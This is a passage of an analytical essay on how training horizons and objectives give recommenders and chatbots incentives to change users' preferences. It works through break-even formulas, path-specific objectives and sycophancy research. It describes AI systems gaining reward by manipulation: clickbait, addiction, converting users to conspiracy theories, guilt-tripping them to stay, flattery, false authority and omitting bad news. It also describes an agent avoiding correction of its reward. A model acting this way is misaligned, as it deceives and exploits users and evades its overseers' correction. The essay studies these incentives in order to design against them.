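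A field experiment shows why short tests can mislead. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) studied a platform's temporary campaign to promote a social good. The campaign changed what users did, the recommender learned from their behaviour and changed what it showed them, and engagement stayed higher after the campaign ended. The researchers conclude that platforms should judge such campaigns by their long-term effects on the whole system. They also describe the extra engagement as a backfire. Under a long-term engagement objective, it would have counted as a success, so measuring for longer wouldn't have been enough without also deciding what to measure.

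There is still little evidence about what happens to people over months. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us About Building* (2025), which describes building a platform for news recommendation research, says its authors know of little or no published research on how users' experience of recommenders develops over time. They also found no established answer to how long a change takes to have an effect, or how long the effect lasts after the change ends. A developer would need to know both to choose a horizon.

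### When the cost doesn't reach the reward

Lengthening the horizon helps only if the later harm lowers the reward. Carroll and colleagues state this condition when they argue that longer horizons can discourage clickbait. The condition can fail even when the horizon is long enough to include the harm.

If a user leaves for good after one piece of clickbait, and training records a zero for each of the nine recommendations she misses, clickbait earns 3 points over ten steps and news earns 20. A long horizon then favors news even more strongly than when she stays but is dissatisfied. But if training stops recording when she leaves and scores the recommender by its average reward per recommendation, clickbait scores 3 and news scores 2. The recommender then learns to show clickbait, which erodes users' trust and drives them away. Training on separate sessions has a similar weakness, because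 a session that never happens produces no data. A bonus at the end of each session can correct for this if it reflects how often users who finish a session in the same state come back.

Other users stay and never notice the harm. Someone who believes a false story about a medicine has no reason to feel let down by the headline. If such a user keeps giving 3 points for misleading stories and 2 for accurate ones, the misleading stories score 1 point higher over one step and 10 points higher over ten. The longer horizon increases their apparent benefit and still doesn't reveal the harm. The same could happen with a chatbot if its bad advice does harm years later, or if the user blames the harm on something else.

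Even when users do notice a harm, the data may not show it. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us About Building* observes that many newsletter readers only read the headlines. Their clicks therefore don't show whether they are satisfied. Surveys can fill some of this gap, but they can't reveal a harm that the user doesn't know about.

A user may also come to like the result. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat well. An assistant trained to maximize her future satisfaction might learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than continually encouraging her to change her diet. It then supports her unhealthy eating, and she ends up truly satisfied. Neither her later ratings nor a survey would show whether her earlier self would have been horrified. A longer horizon gives the assistant more time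 to collect the reward for having changed her mind.

Defenders of long horizons could reply that Alice might get ill and then rate the assistant badly. The reward would then reflect the harm, provided that she experienced it within the horizon, connected it to the assistant and still disliked it. This can all happen within minutes of clicking on clickbait, but it could take decades with a diet.

A single system may face both kinds of case. Carroll and colleagues sketch a hypothetical recommender that can show clickbait at any horizon but needs a longer one to discover how to make people addicted. Lengthening the horizon removes the incentive to show clickbait but may create one to make users addicted. They leave open the empirical question of whether real recommenders find such strategies. If one did, and its reward was watch time, the addicted users would keep watching, so the harm would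 increase its reward over the longer horizon.

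## The case for changing the objective instead of the horizon

In the hypothetical recommender that Carroll and colleagues describe, lengthening the horizon can replace clickbait with addiction, and shortening it can do the reverse. The same reasoning applies to any system that can influence people in more than one way.

At a given horizon, a kind of influence can be impossible for the system, possible but suboptimal, or optimal. As the horizon grows, clickbait goes from optimal to suboptimal, while addiction goes from impossible to optimal, perhaps with a range of horizons in between where the system could cause addiction but would lose reward by doing so.

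Suppose clickbait increases a recommender's reward only at horizons shorter than 5 recommendations, and addiction does so only at horizons of 20 or more. Any horizon from 5 to 19 then avoids rewarding either. But if addiction increases reward from a horizon of 4, every horizon rewards at least one of them. Each further kind of influence has its own thresholds, and a developer can't allow for a kind that nobody has thought of.

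Even a developer who knew all the break-even points would have a problem, because a horizon only sorts rewards by when they arrive. Here are three plans for a recommender, with made-up scores:

| Plan | First step | Each later step | Total over ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show ordinary posts | 2 | 2 | 20 |
| Show provocative posts, which make the user angry | 1 | 3 | 28 |
| Ask what the user likes, then choose posts accordingly | 1 | 3 | 28 |

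The ordinary posts win with a horizon of one step, but the other two plans tie for first with a horizon of three or more. No horizon can break the tie, because the two plans earn the same scores at the same times. Yet most people would want the recommender to raise later scores by using the information it gets from asking its question, rather than by changing the user's temper.

### Tracing how an action earns reward

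Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, turn this difference into a test, using the causal influence diagrams that appear in the argument for short horizons. In their example, a recommender chooses posts using a model of the user's original opinions, and its reward is the number of clicks. The diagram has these arrows:

- original opinions → model of the user → posts
- original opinions → influenced opinions
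- posts → influenced opinions → clicks
- posts → clicks

The system has an "instrumental control incentive" on a variable X if it can change its reward by way of X. More exactly, there is such an incentive if, for every optimal policy π\*,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid \text{observations}] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid \text{observations}]$$

for some alternative decision d. Here U is the total reward, and U with the subscript X_d is the reward if X took the value that d would have given it while the decision otherwise stayed the same. In the example, this is the number of clicks on the posts the user actually saw, from a user whose opinions had been shaped by different posts.

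Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows this incentive exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision, through X, to the reward. Influenced opinions and clicks both lie on such a chain. Original opinions don't, because no arrow leads to them from the posts. The recommender might well do better if a user's original opinions were more predictable, but it can't change them. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) make the same point about chess in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*. A program would gain if its opponent resigned at once, but that doesn't affect its play if no move can cause this.

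A chain of arrows shows only that an incentive is possible, because the posts might not change this user's opinions, or might change them in a way that lowers clicks. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021), which applies the test to media recommenders, adds that a system has a goal of influencing something only if the influence would raise its expected reward. A diagram can therefore rule out such goals but never establish them, as Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) note in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. That still helps a designer who wants to be sure an incentive is absent.

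The horizon isn't part of the test. The example involves a single decision, and the incentive still exists if the posts change the user before she clicks. Shortening the horizon removes the causal chains from today's posts to tomorrow's reward, including the harmless ones, but leaves those within a single step.

Everitt and colleagues propose changing the reward. They would reward the recommender for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts the user would have made with her original opinions, instead of for her actual clicks. Changing her opinions then doesn't increase the reward, though the recommender still has a reason to show her what she likes. The model's predictions must not reflect the effects of earlier posts, so they suggest training it to predict how many clicks each post would get if offered on its own.

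It may be hard to remove a recommender's means of influencing its users. *Discovering Agents* (2022) points out that companies commonly build click predictors from past user data. If people started reacting differently to recommended posts, the data and the predictions would change, and the recommender would adapt. On one plausible reading, such a system still influences people in a goal-directed way. Retraining it on data from its own users can restore a way of influencing them that the designer thought she had removed.

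### Removing the credit for one route

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) extends this idea to long horizons. It divides the state of the world into a "delicate" part and the rest. Something is delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action. The paper's example is a person's political beliefs. A developer may be unable to say which beliefs would be best, and even if she could, it may be wrong for her to build that ranking into a product.

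A path-specific objective gives an action credit for its effects on reward, except for effects that pass through the delicate state:

$$U_{\text{path}}(a) = U(a, \pi, Z_{\bar{a}})$$

Here a is the action being considered, and π is the policy the system expects to follow afterwards. The last term, Z_ā, is the course the delicate state Z would have taken after some default action ā. The objective still adds up reward over the whole horizon, but as though the action had left the person's preferences on their default course.

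If ordinary posts are the default in the table above and the user's temper is treated as delicate, the calculation treats her as calm throughout. A calm user gives provocative posts 1 point, so their total falls from 28 to 10. Ordinary posts still score 20, and asking the question still scores 28 because its benefit doesn't come from changing her temper. The recommender therefore asks the question, which a one-step objective would have discouraged.

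The designer has to choose a default course for preferences. The most principled way is to simulate how they would develop under a policy she trusts. If she can't, she can use a rule of thumb for how preferences usually develop, or hold them at their present value. The substituted values must not depend on the system's action, even indirectly, or the system will again have an incentive to change what people want.

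Holding preferences fixed less carefully can give an assistant a reason to stop them changing. Everitt and colleagues show a similar problem in one of the grid worlds in the reward-tampering paper, where an agent starts with a mistaken reward for collecting rocks, and visiting the user corrects it to reward diamonds. If the agent judges the future by its present reward and foresees that a correction would change its later behaviour, it can have a reason to avoid the user, and it keeps collecting rocks. If it instead plans as though its present reward will govern everything it does later, that reason disappears, and it collects diamonds. Similarly, an assistant that scored the future by Alice's present tastes could have a reason to stop them changing, since it would later have to serve the new ones. A path-specific objective also removes this incentive, because it uses the default course of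 her tastes both to score the future and to work out what the assistant will do later.

The system can still respond to changes that it had no incentive to cause. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short way, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and earns 10. An agent that treats the person's position as delicate plans as if the person will stay on the path whatever it does. The short way then appears to earn nothing, so the agent goes the long way. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short way. The method therefore differs from penalties on induced preference shifts, which discourage the change itself, whether or not the system gains from it.

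### A simulated recommender

Farquhar and colleagues also tried the method in a simulation that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike built in 2020. The simulation has ten types of user and ten types of article. A population of small neural networks recommends articles, and each click earns a reward of 1. Users who click become more likely to return, and all users grow more interested in the topics they see. Every ten training steps, copies of the best-scoring networks replace the worst.

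The researchers treated users' preferences, but not their loyalty, as delicate because they assumed that a recommender may fairly win return visits by giving good service. They then changed the score that decides which networks to copy to use the default course of users' preferences instead of the actual one.

Over 100 runs of 2,000 steps, preferences moved less than with the ordinary score. The recommendations were about as accurate, and loyalty changed at about the same rate. All three ways of choosing the default gave similar results, though simulating a recommender that picks at random did slightly better. None added more than 15% to the training time.

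This modestly supports the claim that a designer can weaken one kind of influence without giving up performance. The simulated users follow rules that the researchers wrote, so the researchers could calculate what each user's preferences would otherwise have been. With real people, they would have to estimate those preferences, and experiments can't fully determine them once effects extend beyond one step. Nobody can show a person a post and then observe how she would have behaved over the following week if the post had had all its other effects but hadn't changed her preferences.

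### Preferences that drift without an incentive

Preferences in the simulation still drifted under the path-specific objective. Even a recommender that picked articles at random moved them somewhat. An accurate one moves them faster, as a side effect of repeatedly showing people topics they already like, which makes them like those topics more.

The method therefore also requires the delicate state to be what Farquhar and colleagues call stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They compare this with the difference between safety and security in computing. Making someone type out a command before deleting their files helps prevent accidental deletion but doesn't stop an intruder. Path-specific objectives suit things that, like those files, are safe from accidents but vulnerable to deliberate harm.

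It is unclear whether people's preferences are stable in this way. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs might be relatively stable, since most people can think for themselves while others push them in many directions. But those pushes may partly cancel out, whereas a recommender can push the same way every day. They also explain that stability could fail if the content that most interests a user, given her present views, would also radicalize her. A recommender with no incentive to radicalize her would still show it to her and could then profit from the result, just as the agent takes the short way once the person is in the river. They know of no general way to prove stability, though a single counterexample can disprove it.

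Side effects like these are why Carroll and colleagues count accidental changes as influence too. A defender of path-specific objectives can accept that and still say that an incentive to change people matters more. A system with such an incentive will search for whatever works on people, including weaknesses that nobody has noticed, and a more capable system will find more of them. A side effect isn't the product of such a search. This argument seems right, but it supports only the claim that influence that comes from an incentive is worse on average. A side effect that reaches millions of users can still do a lot of harm.

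### How clickbait can return

A path-specific objective that excludes a causal path ignores the costs that arise through it as well as the benefits. In the earlier clickbait example, a long horizon helped because it counted the user's loss of trust. If the objective treats her trust as delicate and holds it at its present level, it ignores that loss. Ten pieces of clickbait then appear to earn 30 points, 3 each, while ten pieces of news earn only 20.

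The recommender shows her clickbait and loses her trust. If it then takes her new state into account, it switches to news and ends up with 12 points, the same as a recommender with a horizon of one step. Changing the objective has therefore removed the benefit of the long horizon. Carroll and colleagues find the same problem in their own version of the example. The objective they consider closest to path-specific objectives evaluates each step using the preferences the person would have had without the system, and the best policy under it shows clickbait.

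A designer could repair this by treating tastes as delicate and trust as ordinary, much as the simulation did with preferences and loyalty. The objective then counts the lost trust again, and the recommender goes back to showing news. But the recommender also has an incentive to raise trust by any means that work, and flattery may work as well as accuracy. The designer has to divide a person's mind into parts that the system may use and parts that it may not, and then observe enough of each to tell them apart. Farquhar and colleagues list both tasks among the difficulties of using their method, and say that choosing what to treat as delicate is a complicated ethical decision.

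### No candidate objective worked everywhere

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives on a handful of small examples and found a serious fault in all of them. Some rewarded influence that most people would object to. Others prevented it by being so restrictive that doing nothing was often the only policy they allowed, which would rule out a useful tutor or therapy chatbot.

One of the paper's examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, shows why holding preferences fixed isn't enough. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although the life would make him miserable. An assistant that scores the future by his present ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though the poet he becomes rates every step at −10. The assistant gains nothing from changing what he wants. His preferences change because he lives the life his earlier self asked for, and the objective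 gives no weight to his later self's complaint. The objective that the paper matches to path-specific objectives also fails here.

Each objective was evaluated with perfect information about what people would want in every state and how those wants would change, so better measurement alone wouldn't solve the problem. Someone would still have to decide which version of Derek's preferences the assistant should serve.

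The finding limits the case for changing the objective, but it doesn't prove that no objective could work. All eight objectives add up rewards over time, and the researchers built their small examples to expose failures. They also labelled the results good or bad by their own judgement, which they invite readers to dispute. A developer only needs an objective that works for her product, rather than in every example, and in some products the different versions of a user will mostly agree. Someone learning to type, for example, probably won't regret getting faster. It is much harder to say in advance which changes a companion chatbot's users would accept.

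## When influence repays its cost: horizon, discounting and break-even points

Under real-time reward, a system can increase its total reward by changing people's preferences. Whether it does depends on how much reward it loses by making the change, how much it gains from it and how many steps count. Carroll and colleagues (2024) explain the conflicting advice about horizons by separating three effects of lengthening the horizon.

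Longer training episodes make more kinds of influence possible without ruling any out. Some kinds, such as teaching someone a difficult idea or manipulating their tastes, take several steps. If a kind of influence takes at least N steps and every training episode is shorter than that, the system can't carry it out during training.

While a system works on changing someone, it usually passes up actions that would bring more reward now. This lost reward is the opportunity cost of influence. A longer horizon gives the system more time to recover it, so more influence becomes worthwhile.

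Finally, long-term downsides start to count, as they do with clickbait. This effect favours long horizons, unlike the first two, which favour short ones. A given kind of influence can show any combination of the three.

In *Control-Theoretic Content Moderation* (2026), a simulated moderator plans ahead using a model of how users will respond. When it looked no more than one step ahead, bans made up a large share of its early decisions because the lasting loss of activity fell outside its horizon. A longer horizon made bans unattractive and warnings more attractive, because it included this loss and the effects of warnings on users' later behaviour. Most of the improvement came within a horizon of 15 steps. A second moderator, which corrected its course using feedback from the whole platform, did about as well with no look-ahead, so feedback again substituted for a longer horizon.

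### Influence as an investment

Suppose that influencing a user costs a chatbot c points per turn for k turns, compared with the best it could do without influencing her. After that, it gains g points per turn for good. Over H turns, the total cost is kc and the total gain is (H − k)g, so influence pays when

$$(H-k)g > kc, \quad\text{or}\quad H > k\left(1+\frac{c}{g}\right)$$

If the chatbot gives up 1 point per turn for 5 turns and then gains half a point per turn, it breaks even after 15 turns. Influence therefore raises its total score only if the horizon H is at least 16 turns.

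With discounting and no fixed end, the cost is c(1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ) and the gain is gγᵏ/(1 − γ). The denominators cancel, which leaves

$$\gamma > \left(\frac{c}{c+g}\right)^{1/k}$$

In the example, the break-even discount factor is the fifth root of 2/3, or about 0.92. Its effective horizon is just under 13 turns, but an episode has to last 16 turns for the same influence to be worthwhile. The difference arises because rewards beyond the effective horizon still carry some weight, which is enough here to make the influence worthwhile.

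Changing the made-up numbers moves the break-even point a long way:

| Cost per turn (c) | Turns of effort (k) | Later gain per turn (g) | Pays from H | Pays when γ is above | Effective horizon at that γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.5 | 16 | 0.92 | 12.8 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.25 | 26 | 0.96 | 22.9 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.5 | 31 | 0.96 | 25.2 |
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 6 | 0.62 | 2.6 |

The last row matters for anyone who relies on a short horizon to make slow influence impossible. A three-turn episode rules out influence that takes five turns, but a discount factor with an effective horizon of three turns doesn't, because the episode continues and a large enough gain still outweighs the cost after discounting. A developer who wants a hard limit has to cut off the reward rather than just discount it.

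### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the 2024 paper, Bob never wants to see conspiracy theories unless a recommender turns him into a believer. In his original state, he gives 10 points to a step in which the system does nothing and −100 to a step in which it shows him conspiracy theories. Once he believes them, he gives 100 when the system shows him more and −100 when it does nothing. One exposure converts him, and one step of inaction brings him back.

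| Horizon | Always do nothing | Always show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |

Converting Bob therefore pays from H = 3. The investment formula gives the same answer. Compared with doing nothing, the first exposure costs 110 points and each later one gains 90, so H must exceed 200/90, or about 2.2. Under discounting, γ must exceed 110/200 = 0.55. (Carroll and colleagues also put the switch at the third step in their main text. Two of their summary tables have it paying earlier, which doesn't fit the scores.)

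A short horizon stops the system from converting Bob, but it doesn't help him if he arrives already converted. Showing a believer another conspiracy theory earns 100 points and doing nothing earns −100, so even a system with a one-step horizon keeps showing him conspiracy theories. This counts as influence because Bob would have returned to his original state if the system had done nothing. With these scores, the objective of a one-step system favors keeping a person in whatever state they are already in.

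Lowering the original Bob's score from −100 to −1,000 delays the break-even point to H = 13, or a γ of about 0.92, but doesn't eliminate it. One could argue for the lower score because, if Bob would hate to be a conspiracy theorist for the rest of his life, his objection should grow with the length of that life. To eliminate the break-even point, the original Bob would have to set his score in response to what the converted Bob will say, which Carroll and colleagues compare to strategic voting. If the original Bob may do this, so may the converted Bob, who can raise his own scores until conversion is worthwhile again, and the two could keep adjusting their scores indefinitely.

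### Users who leave

A chatbot receives no further reward from a user who has left. If a user stays after each turn with probability p, the chance that she is still there t turns later is pᵗ, so expected reward shrinks exactly as it would under a discount factor of p. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) uses the same equivalence to interpret the discount factor γ as the probability that an episode continues. If the developer also discounts by γ, the break-even condition applies to the product γp.

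In the example where influence takes five turns, γp has to exceed 0.92. If γ is 0.99, the chance of leaving must be below about 7% per turn. With no discounting, conversations must last more than 12.8 turns on average.

Most chatbot conversations are shorter than that. *ShareChat* (2025) describes 142,808 conversations that people had shared from five platforms, with an average of 4.62 turns. In a subset of the same data, *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) finds averages of 1.6 turns for Perplexity, 7.5 for ChatGPT and 11.2 for Gemini. Conversations with companies' own customer-service bots seem to be short too. In the production traffic that *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) analyses, about a quarter of conversations had one user message, the median had three, and the 95th percentile was ten.

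Going by averages, the five-turn influence wouldn't break even within one conversation on any of these platforms. Influence like Bob's, which works in one step and brings a large gain, needs an average of only 2.2 turns to break even.

But the average number of turns doesn't show how long the people most worth influencing stay. If everyone in *ShareChat* had the same chance of leaving after each turn, an average of 4.62 turns would imply a median of 3. The actual median is 2, so many people must leave very early while a few stay for a long time.

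Suppose that 85% of users have a 50% chance of leaving after each turn, and the other 15% have a 5% chance. Conversations then last 4.7 turns on average with a median of 2, close to the real figures. A chatbot that starts the five-turn influence immediately loses about 1.1 points per user. If it behaves normally for five turns first, most of the quick leavers have gone, and 81% of the remaining users are from the group with a 5% chance of leaving. Starting the influence at that point gains about 2.3 points per remaining user. So a policy that influences only people in long conversations can increase reward even when influencing everyone would reduce it.

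The equivalence with discounting also assumes that the chatbot doesn't affect when people leave. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) warns that a constant discount factor may be inaccurate when the end of an episode depends on states or actions, as it very often will with influence. Suppose a user gives every reply 1 point and has a 20% chance of leaving after each turn. Her expected total is 5 points. If the chatbot makes her feel guilty about leaving, she gives that reply 0 points, but her chance of leaving drops to 10% starting with that turn. Her expected total is now 0.9 × 10 = 9 points. The investment formula would leave out this gain entirely, because her ratings never rise above their old level and g would therefore be zero.

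But if the effort to change her drives her away before the gains arrive, the total loss is greater than the lost ratings alone.

### Influence that fades

People may also drift back to their old preferences. Suppose the gain starts at g and keeps only a fraction φ of its size from one turn to the next. Even over an endless conversation without discounting, the total gain can't exceed g/(1 − φ), so influence can never pay unless

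$$\frac{g}{1-\varphi} > kc$$

In the five-turn example the cost is 5 points, so φ has to exceed 0.9. If the gain shrinks by a tenth or more each turn, no horizon is long enough to repay the cost. If it shrinks by a twentieth, the total gain exceeds the cost from H = 19 instead of 16, and the discount factor has to exceed 0.96 instead of 0.92. Unlike leaving, fading shrinks the gains without reducing the cost.

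The best evidence on how quickly an AI system's influence fades comes from experiments on persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), UK adults discussed a political issue with a model told to persuade them. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the immediate change in opinion remained. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that a persuasive effect of 12.9 percentage points fell to 1.9 after a median of ten months.

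People kept about 15% of the change after ten months, whereas losing 60% every month would have left almost none. This suggests that fading slows down, though the comparison is rough because the experiments and models were different. To a system with a very long horizon, the small part that lasts matters more than the fast early loss.

Some changes may not fade within two weeks. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found that a chatbot's effect on people's moral judgements was at least as large two weeks later, but the study had only about 50 participants and the later result was barely significant. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) followed 400 people and found the same effect on intellectual humility after 14 days as immediately after the conversation, though the margin of error is wide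 enough that about half the effect could have been lost.

These rates are per month, but the break-even calculation needs rates per turn, so the answer depends on how often people talk to the chatbot. If 40% of the gain remains after a month and it fades at a steady rate, someone who has nine turns a month keeps just over 90% of it from one turn to the next. In the example, influence could eventually break even for this user but not for someone who uses the chatbot less.

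All four experiments measured opinions or attitudes, and none measured whether people rated the chatbot higher afterwards. A person can change her mind about immigration policy without becoming easier to please. The figures therefore show how long a chatbot's influence can last, but they are only weak evidence of how much reward a system could gain from it.

### A theorem about long horizons

Carroll and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a long enough horizon always makes influence optimal. They consider a person with two possible preference states, the original θ₀ and an altered θ₁. Write r̄ for the average real-time reward per step over an endless future, s₀ for the starting state, s′ for the state just after the system has altered the person, and Π₀ for the set of policies that never alter them. The theorem applies if there is some policy π and some positive number ε such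 that

$$\bar{r}(\pi, s', \theta_1) - \max_{\pi_0 \in \Pi_0} \bar{r}(\pi_0, s_0, \theta_0) > \varepsilon$$

If the system can, in the long run, get more reward per step from the altered person than it could ever get by leaving them as they were, real-time reward creates an influence incentive at every sufficiently long horizon.

The proof uses the same reasoning as the investment formula. Build a policy that goes by the shortest route to a state where it can influence the person, influences them, and then follows π. The steps before the change may be very costly, but there is a fixed number of them, so their contribution to the average shrinks towards zero as the horizon grows. The new policy therefore has a long-run average more than ε higher than that of any policy that leaves the person alone. Over h steps, for large enough h, that adds up to a lead of more than εh points. There are finitely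 many fixed policies to beat, so at some horizon the new policy has overtaken all of them. (A policy that behaves differently as the episode runs out can do better than a fixed one, but only by a bounded amount, and the lead keeps growing.)

The theorem doesn't specify how long "sufficiently long" is. If the five turns of effort added only 0.01 points to each later turn, influence would produce a net gain only from H = 506, or with γ above 0.998. A developer who trains on ten-turn conversations could accept the theorem and not need to worry about that kind of influence.

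Its assumptions are also strict. The model has finitely many states, exactly two preference states, and deterministic actions. Only a particular influencing action, presumably not the one the system takes when it does nothing, moves the person from θ₀ to θ₁, and the change is irreversible. Bob's case breaks the last assumption, because inaction restores his original preferences. Converting him is still worthwhile at long horizons, since the system can avoid inaction.

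If people can recover by themselves, the system has to keep changing them, and it loses points each time. Suppose that after each step as a believer, Bob has a probability q of returning to his original state. Each conversion loses 110 points and then gains 90 points per step for an average of 1/q steps. Over a long enough horizon, repeated conversion beats inaction when 90/q exceeds 110, which means q is below about 82%. Assuming that people can't recover makes the proof simpler, but the conclusion can hold without that assumption.

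The argument depends mostly on the condition about averages. This condition seems easy to satisfy, since a person who has lower standards or has come to depend on the system may well give higher ratings indefinitely. It fails if people get used to whatever pleased them and go back to rating as they did before. The two averages are then equal and the theorem does not apply, even if a temporary gain makes influence worthwhile at some shorter horizon.

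The theorem covers both helpful and harmful influence, as does the definition of an influence incentive. It doesn't show that training would find such a policy.

### From impossible to possible to optimal

As the horizon H grows, a kind of influence can move between impossible, possible but suboptimal, and optimal. Carroll and colleagues call this sequence an "optimality progression". They expect many kinds of influence to go from impossible to possible to optimal and stay there. For example, influence that takes five turns might be impossible up to H = 4, suboptimal from 5 to 14, break even at 15, and be optimal from 16 onward.

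The paper also works through a case in which influence becomes worthwhile as the horizon lengthens, then stops being worthwhile as it lengthens further. The system's first action commits it either to doing nothing, which earns 1 point per step, or to influencing the person, which loses 10 points in each of the first two steps. The influenced person then yields 9 points, and this reward falls by a point each step, eventually becoming negative.

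| Horizon | Total without influence | Total with influence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | −20 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 24 |
| 15 | 15 | 19 |
| 16 | 16 | 15 |

With a horizon (H) of one step, the system can't alter the person, because the first step is only preparation. From H = 2 it can, but influence earns more points than no influence only from H = 6 to H = 15. The difference is greatest at H = 10 and H = 11, where it is 14 points. Influence earns more whenever −½H² + 10.5H − 41 is positive.

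This window exists because of how the later rewards change from step to step. If the altered person gave a steady 10 points per step, influence would produce a net gain at every horizon of 5 or more. If they gave 3 points, then 2, then 1 and so on, it would never produce one.

A developer whose training horizon falls inside the window could remove the incentive by moving the horizon out of it in either direction. But shortening the horizon from 20 steps to 10 in the hope of making the system safer would create the incentive, as would lengthening it from 5 to 10 to catch long-term costs. A developer can't determine which side of a break-even point a horizon is on just from knowing that it is shorter than before.

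With discounting over an endless episode, by contrast, no value of γ makes the influence worthwhile in this case. It comes closest at a γ of about 0.8, where it is still 7 points short of breaking even. Any discount factor high enough to count much of the early gain also counts some of the later losses, whereas an episode that ends after ten steps excludes those losses. A hard limit is better at ruling out slow influence, but it can also hide losses that come later.

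As the horizon grows, influence can even switch between optimal and suboptimal forever. Carroll and colleagues construct a case in which influencing a person earns 1 point at every step, while leaving them alone earns a small first reward, say 0.6, then 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on. After one step influence is ahead, 1 to 0.6. After two steps it is behind, 2 to 2.6, and after three it is ahead again, 3 to 2.6. The pattern continues, so influence is optimal only at odd horizons. Carroll and colleagues regard such cases as contrived and expect real kinds of influence to switch only a few times.

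The endless switching comes from cutting off the reward abruptly, and it can't happen with a rising discount factor. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) shows that every Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions has a discount factor above which the best policies stay the same. This also holds for real-time reward, because the preference state can be treated as part of the ordinary state. The policy that stays best may still be one that influences the person. In the odd-and-even example, leaving the person alone is best whenever γ is above 2/3, but if the small first reward were 0.4 instead of 0.6, influence would be best at every γ.

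### Why break-even points are hard to rely on

To choose a horizon safely below the break-even point for each kind of influence, a developer would need accurate estimates of c, g and k, because small errors can move that point substantially. In the five-turn example, changing the later gain by a quarter of a point moves the break-even horizon by ten turns.

The break-even point also depends on how good the chatbot is at changing people. A better one needs fewer turns and gives up less reward along the way. If it needed 2 turns instead of 5 and gave up 0.2 points per turn instead of 1, influence would increase total reward at horizons of H = 3 or more, rather than H = 16 or more. A horizon that was safe for one model may therefore be too long for its successor, even if users and ratings stay the same.

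There is some evidence that influence per turn varies this much between systems. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI systems wrote an average of 294 words per reply and persuaded people more than champion debaters did, in conversations with a median of six turns. When the researchers limited the AI to replies of about 50 words, sent at the speed of a human writer, conversations lasted almost exactly as long but the change in opinion was 4.2 percentage points smaller. The models had instructions to persuade, and nobody was training them on ratings, so the result is evidence about how quickly a system can influence someone, not about whether training on ratings would reward it for doing so.

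The formula also assumes that influence starts with a loss. If changing someone involves no initial loss, c is zero and influence produces a net gain as soon as the horizon is longer than the k turns it takes. If the replies that change her are also the ones she rates most highly at the time, as flattery may be, c is negative and the gain begins on the first turn.

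## How much influence pays within a single reply

A user rates a reply after reading it, so the reply can raise its own score by changing her mood or beliefs. A horizon of one turn doesn't prevent this, because the change and the rating happen in the same turn.

Write θ for the user's preference state before she reads reply a, and θ′ for her state afterwards. Her rating then has two parts:

$$R_{\theta'}(a) = R_{\theta}(a) + \left[R_{\theta'}(a) - R_{\theta}(a)\right]$$

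The first part is the reward the reply would get from the user as she was before reading it, and the part in brackets is the reward it gets by changing her. Single-turn training uses only the sum, so it can't separate the two.

This changes the result for Bob and the conspiracy theories. If his original self rates the first exposure, he gives it −100, and converting him yields more reward than doing nothing only at a horizon of at least three steps. If he rates it after it has converted him, he gives it 100, against 10 for doing nothing, so converting him yields more reward even at a horizon of one. Carroll and colleagues call this kind of scoring "final reward" and think ordinary RLHF resembles it, because raters judge replies in retrospect. They also list RLHF as an example of a myopic objective. Both descriptions fit, because training optimizes over a single turn and the rater judges at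 the end of that turn.

They name flattery, an authoritative tone and hiding information as ways to win a rater over. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to check her tenancy agreement. Praising her sharp questions puts her in a good mood. Stating flatly that a clause is unenforceable makes the answer seem reliable, whether or not it is. Leaving out an expensive clause avoids bad news that might have lowered her rating. Omission can earn a higher score than honesty, but it fits the definition of influence awkwardly, because a chatbot that did nothing would have left her equally ignorant.

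In ordinary RLHF the effect is indirect. A reply can't influence the reward model as it could a person, but the model was trained on the choices of people who had read the replies, so it gives high scores to whatever swayed those people.

Some flattery pleases people without changing them. A user who already thinks her poem is good will enjoy hearing so, and that enjoyment belongs to the first part of the rating. Evidence that people prefer agreeable replies therefore doesn't by itself show influence. Misleading someone about the quality of one answer also doesn't necessarily change what she wants next month.

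### What raters reward

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The assistants gave warmer feedback on an argument or poem when the user claimed to like it. Accuracy fell by up to 27% when a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer. When users questioned correct answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

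The researchers tested whether human ratings might be partly responsible, using 15,000 pairs of replies from data Anthropic had collected to train helpful assistants. GPT-4 compared the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's views. A statistical model estimated how much each feature affected which reply people preferred. Agreement with the user was consistently among the best predictors. But truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be preferred, and no single feature changed that likelihood by more than about 6 percentage points.

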